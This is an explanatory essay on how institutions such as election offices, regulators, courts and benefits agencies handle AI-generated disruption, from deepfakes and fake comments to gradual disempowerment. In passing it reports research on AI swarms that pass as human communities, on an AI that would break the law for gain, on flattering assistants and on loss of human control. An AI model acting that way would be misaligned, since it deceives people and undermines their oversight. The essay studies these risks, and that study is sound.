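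Decentralised finance consists of trading and lending programs that run on shared public ledgers such as Ethereum. It has an excellent record of transactions, but a record alone is not enough to reverse them. In June 2016, an attacker drained about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, from an investment fund called The DAO. Reversing the theft took a month and required most of the network's operators to adopt new software. A minority refused and continued the original ledger, where the theft was never reversed.

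A benefits agency could copy the threshold more easily than the rest. Suppose its AI system decides 1,000 claims a day and normally refuses about 160. A fault adds 40 wrongful refusals a day, bringing the total to about 200. The agency could hold all refusals for human review on any day when they reached 190. If claims vary only by chance, this would catch the fault on about four days in five and cause a false alarm once or twice a year.

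The agency would still lack the market's best warning signal, a public price that thousands of people watch. Its threshold would miss a fault that caused the wrong people to be refused without changing the total number of refusals, so staff would also need to recheck a random sample of decisions every day.

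## Elections, public consultations and court filings

A stock exchange can reject an AI agent's order without knowing who sent it. Election offices, regulators and courts have less freedom to refuse, because the law requires them to hear from the public. When outsiders use AI to produce fake comments or invented legal citations, these institutions can't switch the AI off. They can respond in three ways:

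- **Cut off the source.** A platform or AI developer suspends the accounts behind the material.
- **Restrict or verify what comes in.** The institution checks identities, limits submissions or makes people vouch for their accuracy.
- **Annul and repeat.** A court or official cancels the result, and the institution runs the process again.

The second response leaves a gap in elections, because fake videos go directly to voters. The election office can check who votes, but it has no way to check what those people have watched.

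### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had been far behind in the polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on November 24, 2024, after campaigning largely on TikTok. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on December 2. Two days later the president declassified intelligence reports about the campaign. On December 6, after Romanians abroad had started voting in the runoff, the court annulled the whole election.

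The intelligence services reported that about 25,000 TikTok accounts became very active in the two weeks before the vote. One man had paid $381,000 to TikTok users who promoted Georgescu, although Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. The services also counted more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems. The court concluded that undeclared funding and the hidden use of digital technology and AI had manipulated voters and given one candidate an unfair advantage.

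The court did not identify an AI system, show what it had produced or estimate how many votes it had changed. The published reports mostly concern coordinated accounts and paid influencers, which a campaign can organise without generative AI. The case is therefore a precedent for annulling an election over online manipulation, but it is weak evidence that AI can change the result of one.

Foreign involvement was also disputed. Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the documents contained no concrete evidence of Russian interference. Romanian journalists reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu.

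The Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts, set out general standards for when a court may annul an election in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). It did not judge the Romanian case. According to Bursa's *Venice Commission*, proven irregularities must have had a real effect on the outcome, and courts should rarely annul an election on their own initiative. Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic* adds that annulment must do less harm than accepting the flawed result.

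Romania's court acted on its own initiative, and nobody could appeal its decision. *Venice Commission*, by the Romanian rights group APADOR-CH, objects to both. The test of whether manipulation had a real effect is harder to apply. Fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third, so even slight manipulation could have changed who reached the runoff, but the court offered no such calculation.

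The rerun took place in May 2025 without Georgescu, whom election officials had barred. Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won the runoff more than five months after the annulment. The Venice Commission had warned that annulments could cause mistrust and lower turnout, according to JURIST's *Council of Europe determines legal standards for invalidating elections* (2025). Turnout in the first round was about 53%, almost the same as in November 2024, and rose to about 65% in the runoff. These figures are reassuring about participation but are weaker evidence of trust, since people may also vote because they are angry.

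### Fake videos in 2025 and 2026

A platform can act much faster than a court. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news broadcast on Facebook appeared to show candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. Meta removed it, and Connolly won easily.

The US midterms of November 2026 were a harder case. On October 20, a new account on X posted two fraudulent videos about a Democratic Senate candidate. KJZZ's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that researchers attributed them to Storm-1516, a Russian operation, and thought AI had probably helped make them. Fifteen suspected bots shared the post immediately, and about 12 hours later three accounts with large followings shared one of the videos. It had roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours.

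By late on October 21, X had suspended the original account and one of the three large ones, and the other two had deleted their posts, but much of the audience had probably already seen the video. X also removed fake videos attacking the Senate candidates Sherrod Brown and James Talarico, but copies were still online on October 27, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Are the AI Deepfake Videos Targeting Sherrod Brown and James Talarico?* US election officials can ask a platform to remove such a video but usually can't order it to, because the First Amendment protects most political speech.

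American campaigns produced much of the AI-generated material, and did so openly. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee made an advertisement in which a computer-generated Talarico recited his old social media posts, with a small label marking it as AI-generated. No federal rule covers such advertisements, and most state laws on them are untested, according to The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026) reports that by October the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 220 AI-generated political advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with about $50,000 in the 2024 campaign. A platform that removed all of them would have interfered with the election.

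Future campaigns may be harder to trace. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) warns of AI agents that work together and adapt their behaviour to pass as a human community. Fifteen bots that share a post at once are easy to connect, but if each account wrote its own posts and spent months making friends, suspending one would reveal little about the rest. The October videos look more like a cheaper version of an old method than a swarm, because Storm-1516 still relied on influencers and on actors whose faces it swapped using AI.

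### Public comments that nobody wrote

Before a US agency adopts a rule, it normally has to invite and consider public comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, Associated Press, 2021).

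The FCC's consultation on net neutrality drew fake comments on both sides. The broadband industry paid marketing companies more than $4 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, or about 50 cents each. Investigators found no evidence that the internet providers knew about the fraud, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). One college student apparently submitted about 7.7 million fake comments supporting net neutrality, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

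The FCC went ahead with the repeal that December without repeating the consultation. The Attorney General published her findings in May 2021, too late to affect the decision.

The flood of comments was easy to spot because so many were duplicates. Only 6% were unique, according to *Mass, Computer Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a draft study for ACUS, the body that advises US agencies on procedure. A language model can word every comment differently, so agencies can no longer rely on duplicates to detect a flood.

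A more recent campaign shows how hard the checking has become. In 2025, Southern California's air-quality regulator received more than 20,000 comments opposing new rules on gas appliances. The comments came through CiviClick, which calls its advocacy platform AI-powered, according to Government Technology. The board rejected the rules seven to five. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) argues that the emails influenced the agency somewhat, though opponents were also campaigning in other ways.

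The emails' wording and technical data made staff suspicious, so they contacted about 175 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three said they had not written the emails, a spokesperson told Planning Magazine. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 comments were false, and people whose names had been misused may have been more likely to reply. The agency has not established that AI wrote the comments. State lawmakers have asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026).

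The regulator is considering a system to verify that commenters are human. It would stop some automated submissions, but it would not stop a person from submitting comments under other people's names. A confirmation email would help only if the address belonged to the person named. H.R. 9643, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give each federal agency a year to write its own policy on computer-generated and mass comments, so protection would vary between agencies.

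Agencies could also give less weight to the number of comments they receive. A regulator that wants to know whether a rule would make heaters unaffordable needs one comment with good figures, and it can check those figures whether a person or an AI wrote them. A survey of a random sample of residents would measure public opinion better than a count of comments. Elected board members may still find 20,000 emails hard to ignore.

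### Invented citations

Courts receive false material from people who usually don't intend any disruption. Language models sometimes invent legal cases, and lawyers and litigants submit them without checking. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about such errors. On October 10, 2026, it contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. About 59% of the American cases involved people representing themselves.

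These figures undercount the errors, because many judges don't notice invented cases or don't mention them in written decisions. In a California dispute over custody of a dog, one lawyer cited two invented cases, and the opposing firm repeated them in a draft order that a judge signed (Los Angeles Times, *How a custody fight over an old dog*, 2026).

Courts mostly respond with sanctions. Charlotin lists warnings, fines, documents struck from the record and, in one Florida case, a ban on filing anything without a lawyer. By Vaquill's count, the median payment for US lawyers is $3,000 and the largest is about $110,000. Some judges have said they would have imposed lighter sanctions if the lawyer had admitted the mistake promptly, which gives lawyers a reason to correct the record early.

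Sanctions have not stopped the errors. Vaquill counted 207 American cases involving lawyers in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by mid-October. But more lawyers are using AI and more judges are looking for mistakes, so the error rate per AI-assisted filing could be falling. Nobody knows how many such filings there are. Threats to a lawyer's career also don't deter people who represent themselves.

A court could instead check citations automatically when a document arrives. Charlotin has built software that does this. It should work best at catching citations to cases that don't exist. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis in which these made up 53% of the errors. Another 26% misrepresented real cases, and finding those requires a person, or a more capable program, to read the case.

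### More claims, and longer ones

Even accurate filings can overload a court if there are enough of them. Americans without lawyers filed an average of about 23,000 federal lawsuits a year between 2005 and 2022, and 41,490 in 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that the share of civil cases filed by people without lawyers, excluding prisoners' cases, rose from a long-term average of 11% to 16.8%. In the paper's sample of 1,600 complaints, an AI detector flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

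Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that household debt and weaker federal enforcement could explain it. It also calls AI detectors unreliable, but that objection is weaker here because the detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that the share was nearly flat before ChatGPT's release and then climbed by about three percentage points a year. That timing fits AI as a cause but doesn't rule out the others, and neither study claims proof.

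Tribunals in other countries report similar pressure. Adam Hatcher, president of Australia's Fair Work Commission, which hears workplace disputes, said the "only reasonable inference" was that AI was increasing its workload, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. When he tested ChatGPT with a weak claim, it produced a ready-to-file application and a largely invented witness statement in under ten minutes, Mondaq's *Rise Of AI “Slop” Fair Work Claims* reports.

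In Britain, judges also blame AI for part of the growing backlog in employment tribunals, though recent changes to employment law may have contributed. International Business Times UK's *Britain's Employment Tribunal Backlog Hits 64,000 Cases as AI Drafted Claims Rise* describes an NHS employee who used the chatbot Grok to draft a 282-page claim with 67 allegations. He told the judge he would rely on only about a tenth of them but couldn't say which. The Australian figures below come from Dynamic Business.

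| System | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| US federal lawsuits by people without lawyers | About 23,000 a year, 2005–2022 | 41,490 in 2025 |
| Claims to Australia's Fair Work Commission | About 30,000 a year until 2023 | 44,075 in 2024–25; 50,000 to 55,000 projected for 2025–26 |
| Open individual cases in British employment tribunals | 45,000 in March 2025 | 64,000 in March 2026 |

AI developers are poorly placed to help. They could suspend somebody who generated thousands of false claims, but most people who use AI to prepare claims are asking for help with a single dispute, which is a legitimate use.

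### Disclosure rules and page limits

Some courts now require people to disclose their use of AI. In the Northern District of Texas, the disclosure must appear on the first page of a brief, according to Mondaq's *Hey Claude*. Since October 20, 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for the Fair Work Commission has had to say so and check the document's facts and citations. If they don't, the commission can disregard the document, order them to pay costs or dismiss the case, according to Mondaq's *Fair Work Commission Releases New AI Guidance* (2026).

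It is too early to measure the effect of the Australian rule. Judges can use disclosures to decide which documents to check more closely, but this helps less as AI spreads into ordinary office software. The legal journalist Joe Patrice expects that lawyers will eventually have to label everything, which would make the labels useless, according to KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026).

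Page limits save time more directly, and they apply whether or not anyone admits to using AI. In July 2026, two days before his hearing, a man named Hancox sent Britain's Employment Appeal Tribunal a 300-page argument written by ChatGPT, when the limit was 20 pages. Thomson Snell & Passmore's *AI-Generated Pleadings And Submissions* (2026) reports that the judge did not rely on the document but let one ground of his appeal go ahead. The tribunal avoided most of the work without denying him a hearing. Page limits don't reduce the number of claims, though, and BCLP's *EAT Guidance On The Use Of AI By Unrepresented Parties* (2026) expresses doubt that the tribunal's guidance alone will change what people file.

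### The legitimate people kept out

Stricter limits would reduce the number of claims, but they would also stop some people with good cases. Mondaq's *Fair Work Commission’s New Powers To Handle AI-generated Claims* (2026) reports that Gregory Baker, a computing academic with no legal training, used ChatGPT and Claude to organise his evidence and won a case against Macquarie University in August 2026. Cohen-Sasson found that US courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints that looked AI-written, against 53.6% of the others. A ban on AI drafting would also have affected the nearly four in ten AI-flagged complaints that courts did not dismiss.

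Fees are a cruder filter. From 2013, Britain charged up to £1,200 to bring an employment claim, and the number of claims fell by about two-thirds. The share of claims that succeeded also fell, when it should have risen if the fees had mainly discouraged weak claims. The UK Supreme Court struck down the fees in 2017 because they prevented access to justice.

Identity checks can also keep eligible people from voting. An election office that received thousands of forged registrations from AI agents might ask every new voter for documents. Kansas introduced such a requirement in 2013 to keep noncitizens from voting, and it blocked about 31,000 people, roughly 12% of applicants. The federal judge who struck it down in 2018 found that at most 39 noncitizens had registered in the state in 19 years. AI agents could forge far more registrations than that, which would strengthen the case for a check,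 but an office should establish how many there are before it asks everyone for documents.

Institutions can reduce these losses by letting people who fail an online check prove their identity by phone or in person. This takes staff time, which is scarce during a flood of submissions, so institutions need to arrange the staffing beforehand.

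## Gradual replacement of human roles

AI could change an institution even without an error such as an invented citation in a court filing. Suppose a benefits agency replaces a few retiring caseworkers with software each year, and its decisions become faster and more accurate. Each replacement makes sense, and nobody ever has a reason to switch the system off. After fifteen years, however, hardly anyone at the agency can explain the rules, object to a bad new one or refuse to carry it out.

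*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this process could spread through whole societies until people could no longer influence them, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

### From useful software to lost influence

Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions also do so because they depend on human work and thought. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated. It also needs clerks, police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an order.

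AI reduces a government's need for its citizens' work. If software did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies and would lose less by neglecting everyone else. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, compares this with countries funded mainly by oil income, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. The paper exaggerates in claiming that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, but Saudis and Omanis have little say in how their countries are run.

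AI can gradually replace human roles without anyone wanting that outcome, because each organisation adopts it for its own advantage. If one insurer halves the cost of handling claims, its rivals have to follow or lose customers. A manager who keeps human staff for the good of society may only put her company out of business.

Changes in the economy, the state and culture then reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can spend more on lobbying for looser rules, which let them grow further. People who work with AI every day may come to see human decisions as slow and risky, and so vote for more automation. By that stage no single party can reverse the whole process. A company that rehired people would lose business, and a country that acted alone to restrict AI might fall behind its rivals.

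At the extreme, Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose even the means to feed and protect themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) usefully defines a permanent loss of influence as one that people have no realistic way to ever reverse. Dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control isn't enough.

### No trigger, no source and no earlier version

Emergency powers need a triggering event, such as the incident that the AI Kill Switch Act requires or the sharp fall that halts trading on a stock market. If an agency's human workforce shrinks by 5% a year, it will more than halve in 14 years without any single year looking like an emergency. Price bands miss a slow decline in a share's price for the same reason.

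Gradual replacement also has no single source to trace. Thousands of employers buy lawful products from many suppliers, and the products mostly work. A regulator could order one agency to stop using its software, but every other agency would still face the same pressure.

Reversal is harder still because people wouldn't agree on what to restore, or on which year had the right balance between people and software. Claimants who now get an answer in a day don't want the old six-week queue back. Many of the former caseworkers have also retired, and nobody has trained successors.

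### Owners, voters and the law

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, doubts that people would lose their economic power, because if wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to the public. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a type of corporation for AI agents, argues that people would also keep political power, because they could still vote, choose representatives and regulate AI.

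Workers might gain at first. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies, labour's share of national income is above the level that would maximise wages. Technology that reduced the share would therefore raise wages. But the estimate assumes a competitive economy, and the paper warns of political dangers if workers own little of the capital.

These replies all assume that the law will keep working roughly as it does now. A shareholder's income depends on the state enforcing her property rights, and if she loses that income, she may have no job to fall back on. The law is changing too. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that AI agents already help to write laws, and predicts that they will do more of this. Legislators could come to rely on AI to draft the rules meant to control it.

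*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) goes further, with a mathematical model of an AI that wants the same resources as people. In the model, law protects people only under this condition:

**AI's dependence on people + cost of conflict to the AI > share of resources people need**

When the AI no longer needs people, the first term falls to zero and only the cost of conflict protects them. This result assumes the AI would break the law if it benefited, which is a stronger assumption than Kulveit and colleagues need. It suggests that voters should write the rules while governments and companies still need them, but it doesn't show that voters are powerless today.

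### What aligned AI would and wouldn't solve

An aligned AI system reliably does what the people in charge of it intend. The critical notes argue that if developers achieve this, the leaders of the main states and AI companies will have truthful advisers who can warn them if they are losing control. These leaders are also few enough to coordinate. The notes estimate that everyone losing power despite good alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a guess, which the notes label "very rough".

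They also object to treating every handover as a loss. If an AI system decided claims more fairly than tired caseworkers, claimants would be better off with it.

A defender of the argument can reply that the benefits agency's AI may be aligned with the agency's targets, such as short queues and low spending, even where these conflict with what claimants need or what the minister would want if she understood the details. She might then keep her formal power but have little influence over what the agency does. Similarly, the British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, though he has no say in how the government spends it. But English kings lost much of their power through war and revolution, so their history is a poor example of an unnoticed decline.

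Competition could also reward the wrong products. The notes describe a world with about 20 leading AI developers in which most customers prefer an assistant that flatters them to one that tells them unwelcome truths. The writer finds this version of the argument more convincing than expected.

The criticism mainly weakens the claim that all people would lose power. Most people could still lose it to the few who own or direct AI, which the notes acknowledge is a real danger. A claimant with no influence over the benefits agency may not care much whether everyone has lost power or only most people have.

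### Resistance and the pace of adoption

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but omit feedback that slows the decline, such as people noticing what is happening to them and organising. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He also expects countries to diverge rather than decline uniformly, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls companies more tightly. He concedes that current protests are too small to halt AI's spread, and he thinks resistance could lead to serious conflict.

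Figures from 2026 show steady adoption and limited replacement. The share of US firms using AI, measured by the same Census Bureau question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*; Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). At that rate, six percentage points a year, all firms would be using AI in 13 years. Large companies are moving faster. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

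AI's effect on jobs so far is concentrated among young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

These numbers are evidence against any claim that people have already lost their economic role. They are weaker evidence about the future, because Kulveit and colleagues set no timetable and a slow process can still end badly. A firm also counts as a user whether it uses AI to draft a few emails or to run a department. The figure for young workers matters more than its size suggests, because an institution that hires no beginners will later have fewer experienced people to take over from its AI.

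Slow change gives people time to respond, and the critical notes suggest postponing much of the work until the problems are clearer. Waiting is sensible for details nobody can predict, but riskier for measures that depend on people's bargaining power, because that power may shrink in the meantime.

### Who can act slowly

When there is no emergency, the bodies that set the ordinary terms on which institutions use AI hold the mechanisms for halting disruption. Some of their measures limit the amount of AI, while others reserve particular decisions for people regardless of that amount.

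| Holder | Measure | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters and local councils | Caps or bans on data centres | Limits growth in one place | Developers can build elsewhere |
| Legislatures | Tax on AI use | Slows growth and raises money for people who lose work | Companies may move the computing abroad |
| Legislatures and regulators | Ban on AI-only decisions | Reserves a decision to a person | The person may approve everything |
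| Professional bodies | Licence conditions | Keeps a qualified person responsible | Members also gain by protecting their own jobs |
| Unions | Terms in a collective agreement | Reserves tasks to workers | Covers only some workplaces |
| Public purchasers | Contract conditions | Requires human review in public services | Covers only what the government buys |

*Position* proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes and generates. It recommends that governments pass the tax before they come to depend on AI companies for revenue.

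Congress is more likely to act on these questions than it was before the midterms. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect the states to move faster, since Democrats gained six governorships and now hold 30. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists federal proposals that include a fund for retraining workers and a commission on how Congress should respond as AI changes the job market. One bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public. The retraining fund would help people who lose their jobs but wouldn't give them back any say over the institutions that replaced them.

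### The November votes on data centres

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected mandatory public hearings for large industrial projects. Other trackers give slightly different totals.

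Most measures were narrower than the headlines suggested. Many applied only to data centres above a set electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts, or only for a fixed period, such as 180 days. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counts at least six outright bans, despite its title. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that more than three-quarters of voters in Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio, backed a ban.

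The results are evidence for Jedlička's point about resistance. Citizens rather than officials initiated more than half of the measures, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The campaign group Data Center Resistance claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. If that is roughly right, economic power did not become political power in the way Kulveit and colleagues fear, at least in this case.

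But few voters seem to have been thinking about who makes decisions in institutions. They complained mostly about electricity bills, water and pollution. In FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), the director of an Ohio polling institute also traces the opposition to household bills and an overstretched grid. On November 9, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the energy costs of data centres. If it becomes law, some of the opposition may fade even though AI's role in institutions won't have changed.

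The measures may not reduce the amount of AI either. Analysts quoted in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* expect some projects to move to other states, and point out that slower building doesn't necessarily mean weaker demand for computing. State law often protects projects already approved. The National Law Review adds that existing data centres will face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents. A limit on growth could therefore strengthen the companies that have already built the most.

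### Reserving decisions to people

A benefits agency can automate every refusal of a claim even if its town blocks new data centres. Keeping people in charge of those decisions requires a rule that specifically covers them.

California returned to one such rule in 2026, a ban on dismissals decided by AI alone. Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in October 2025 because he thought its restrictions were too broad. Such a ban lets an employer use software to flag poor performance but requires a person to decide on any dismissal. The ban doesn't help a worker whose manager dismisses her because software can now do her job.

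California already had a similar rule for health insurers, which since January 2025 have needed a qualified clinician to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. EU data-protection law gives people a broader right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects.

Unions, professional bodies and government agencies can also set similar terms without new legislation. The agreement that ended the Hollywood writers' strike prevents studios from requiring writers to use AI, though it can't make studios commission more scripts. The American Bar Association's 2024 guidance keeps lawyers responsible for work they prepare with AI. The US government, which buys and uses AI, gave its agencies until April 2026 to put human oversight in place for uses that seriously affect people, but officials can grant waivers.

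The word "solely" is a weak point in these rules. Suppose a manager has to approve 240 recommendations in an eight-hour day. She has two minutes for each, and if she accepts them all, the software is making the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

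Kulveit and colleagues consider limits on delegation "stopgaps", because the competitive pressure to automate continues. A rule that covers every competitor reduces that pressure. If all insurers have to keep human reviewers, for example, none can undercut the others by removing them. The rule also has to give reviewers enough time, access to the full file and the power to overrule the software without penalty. A regulator could check whether reviewers use that power by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many they catch.
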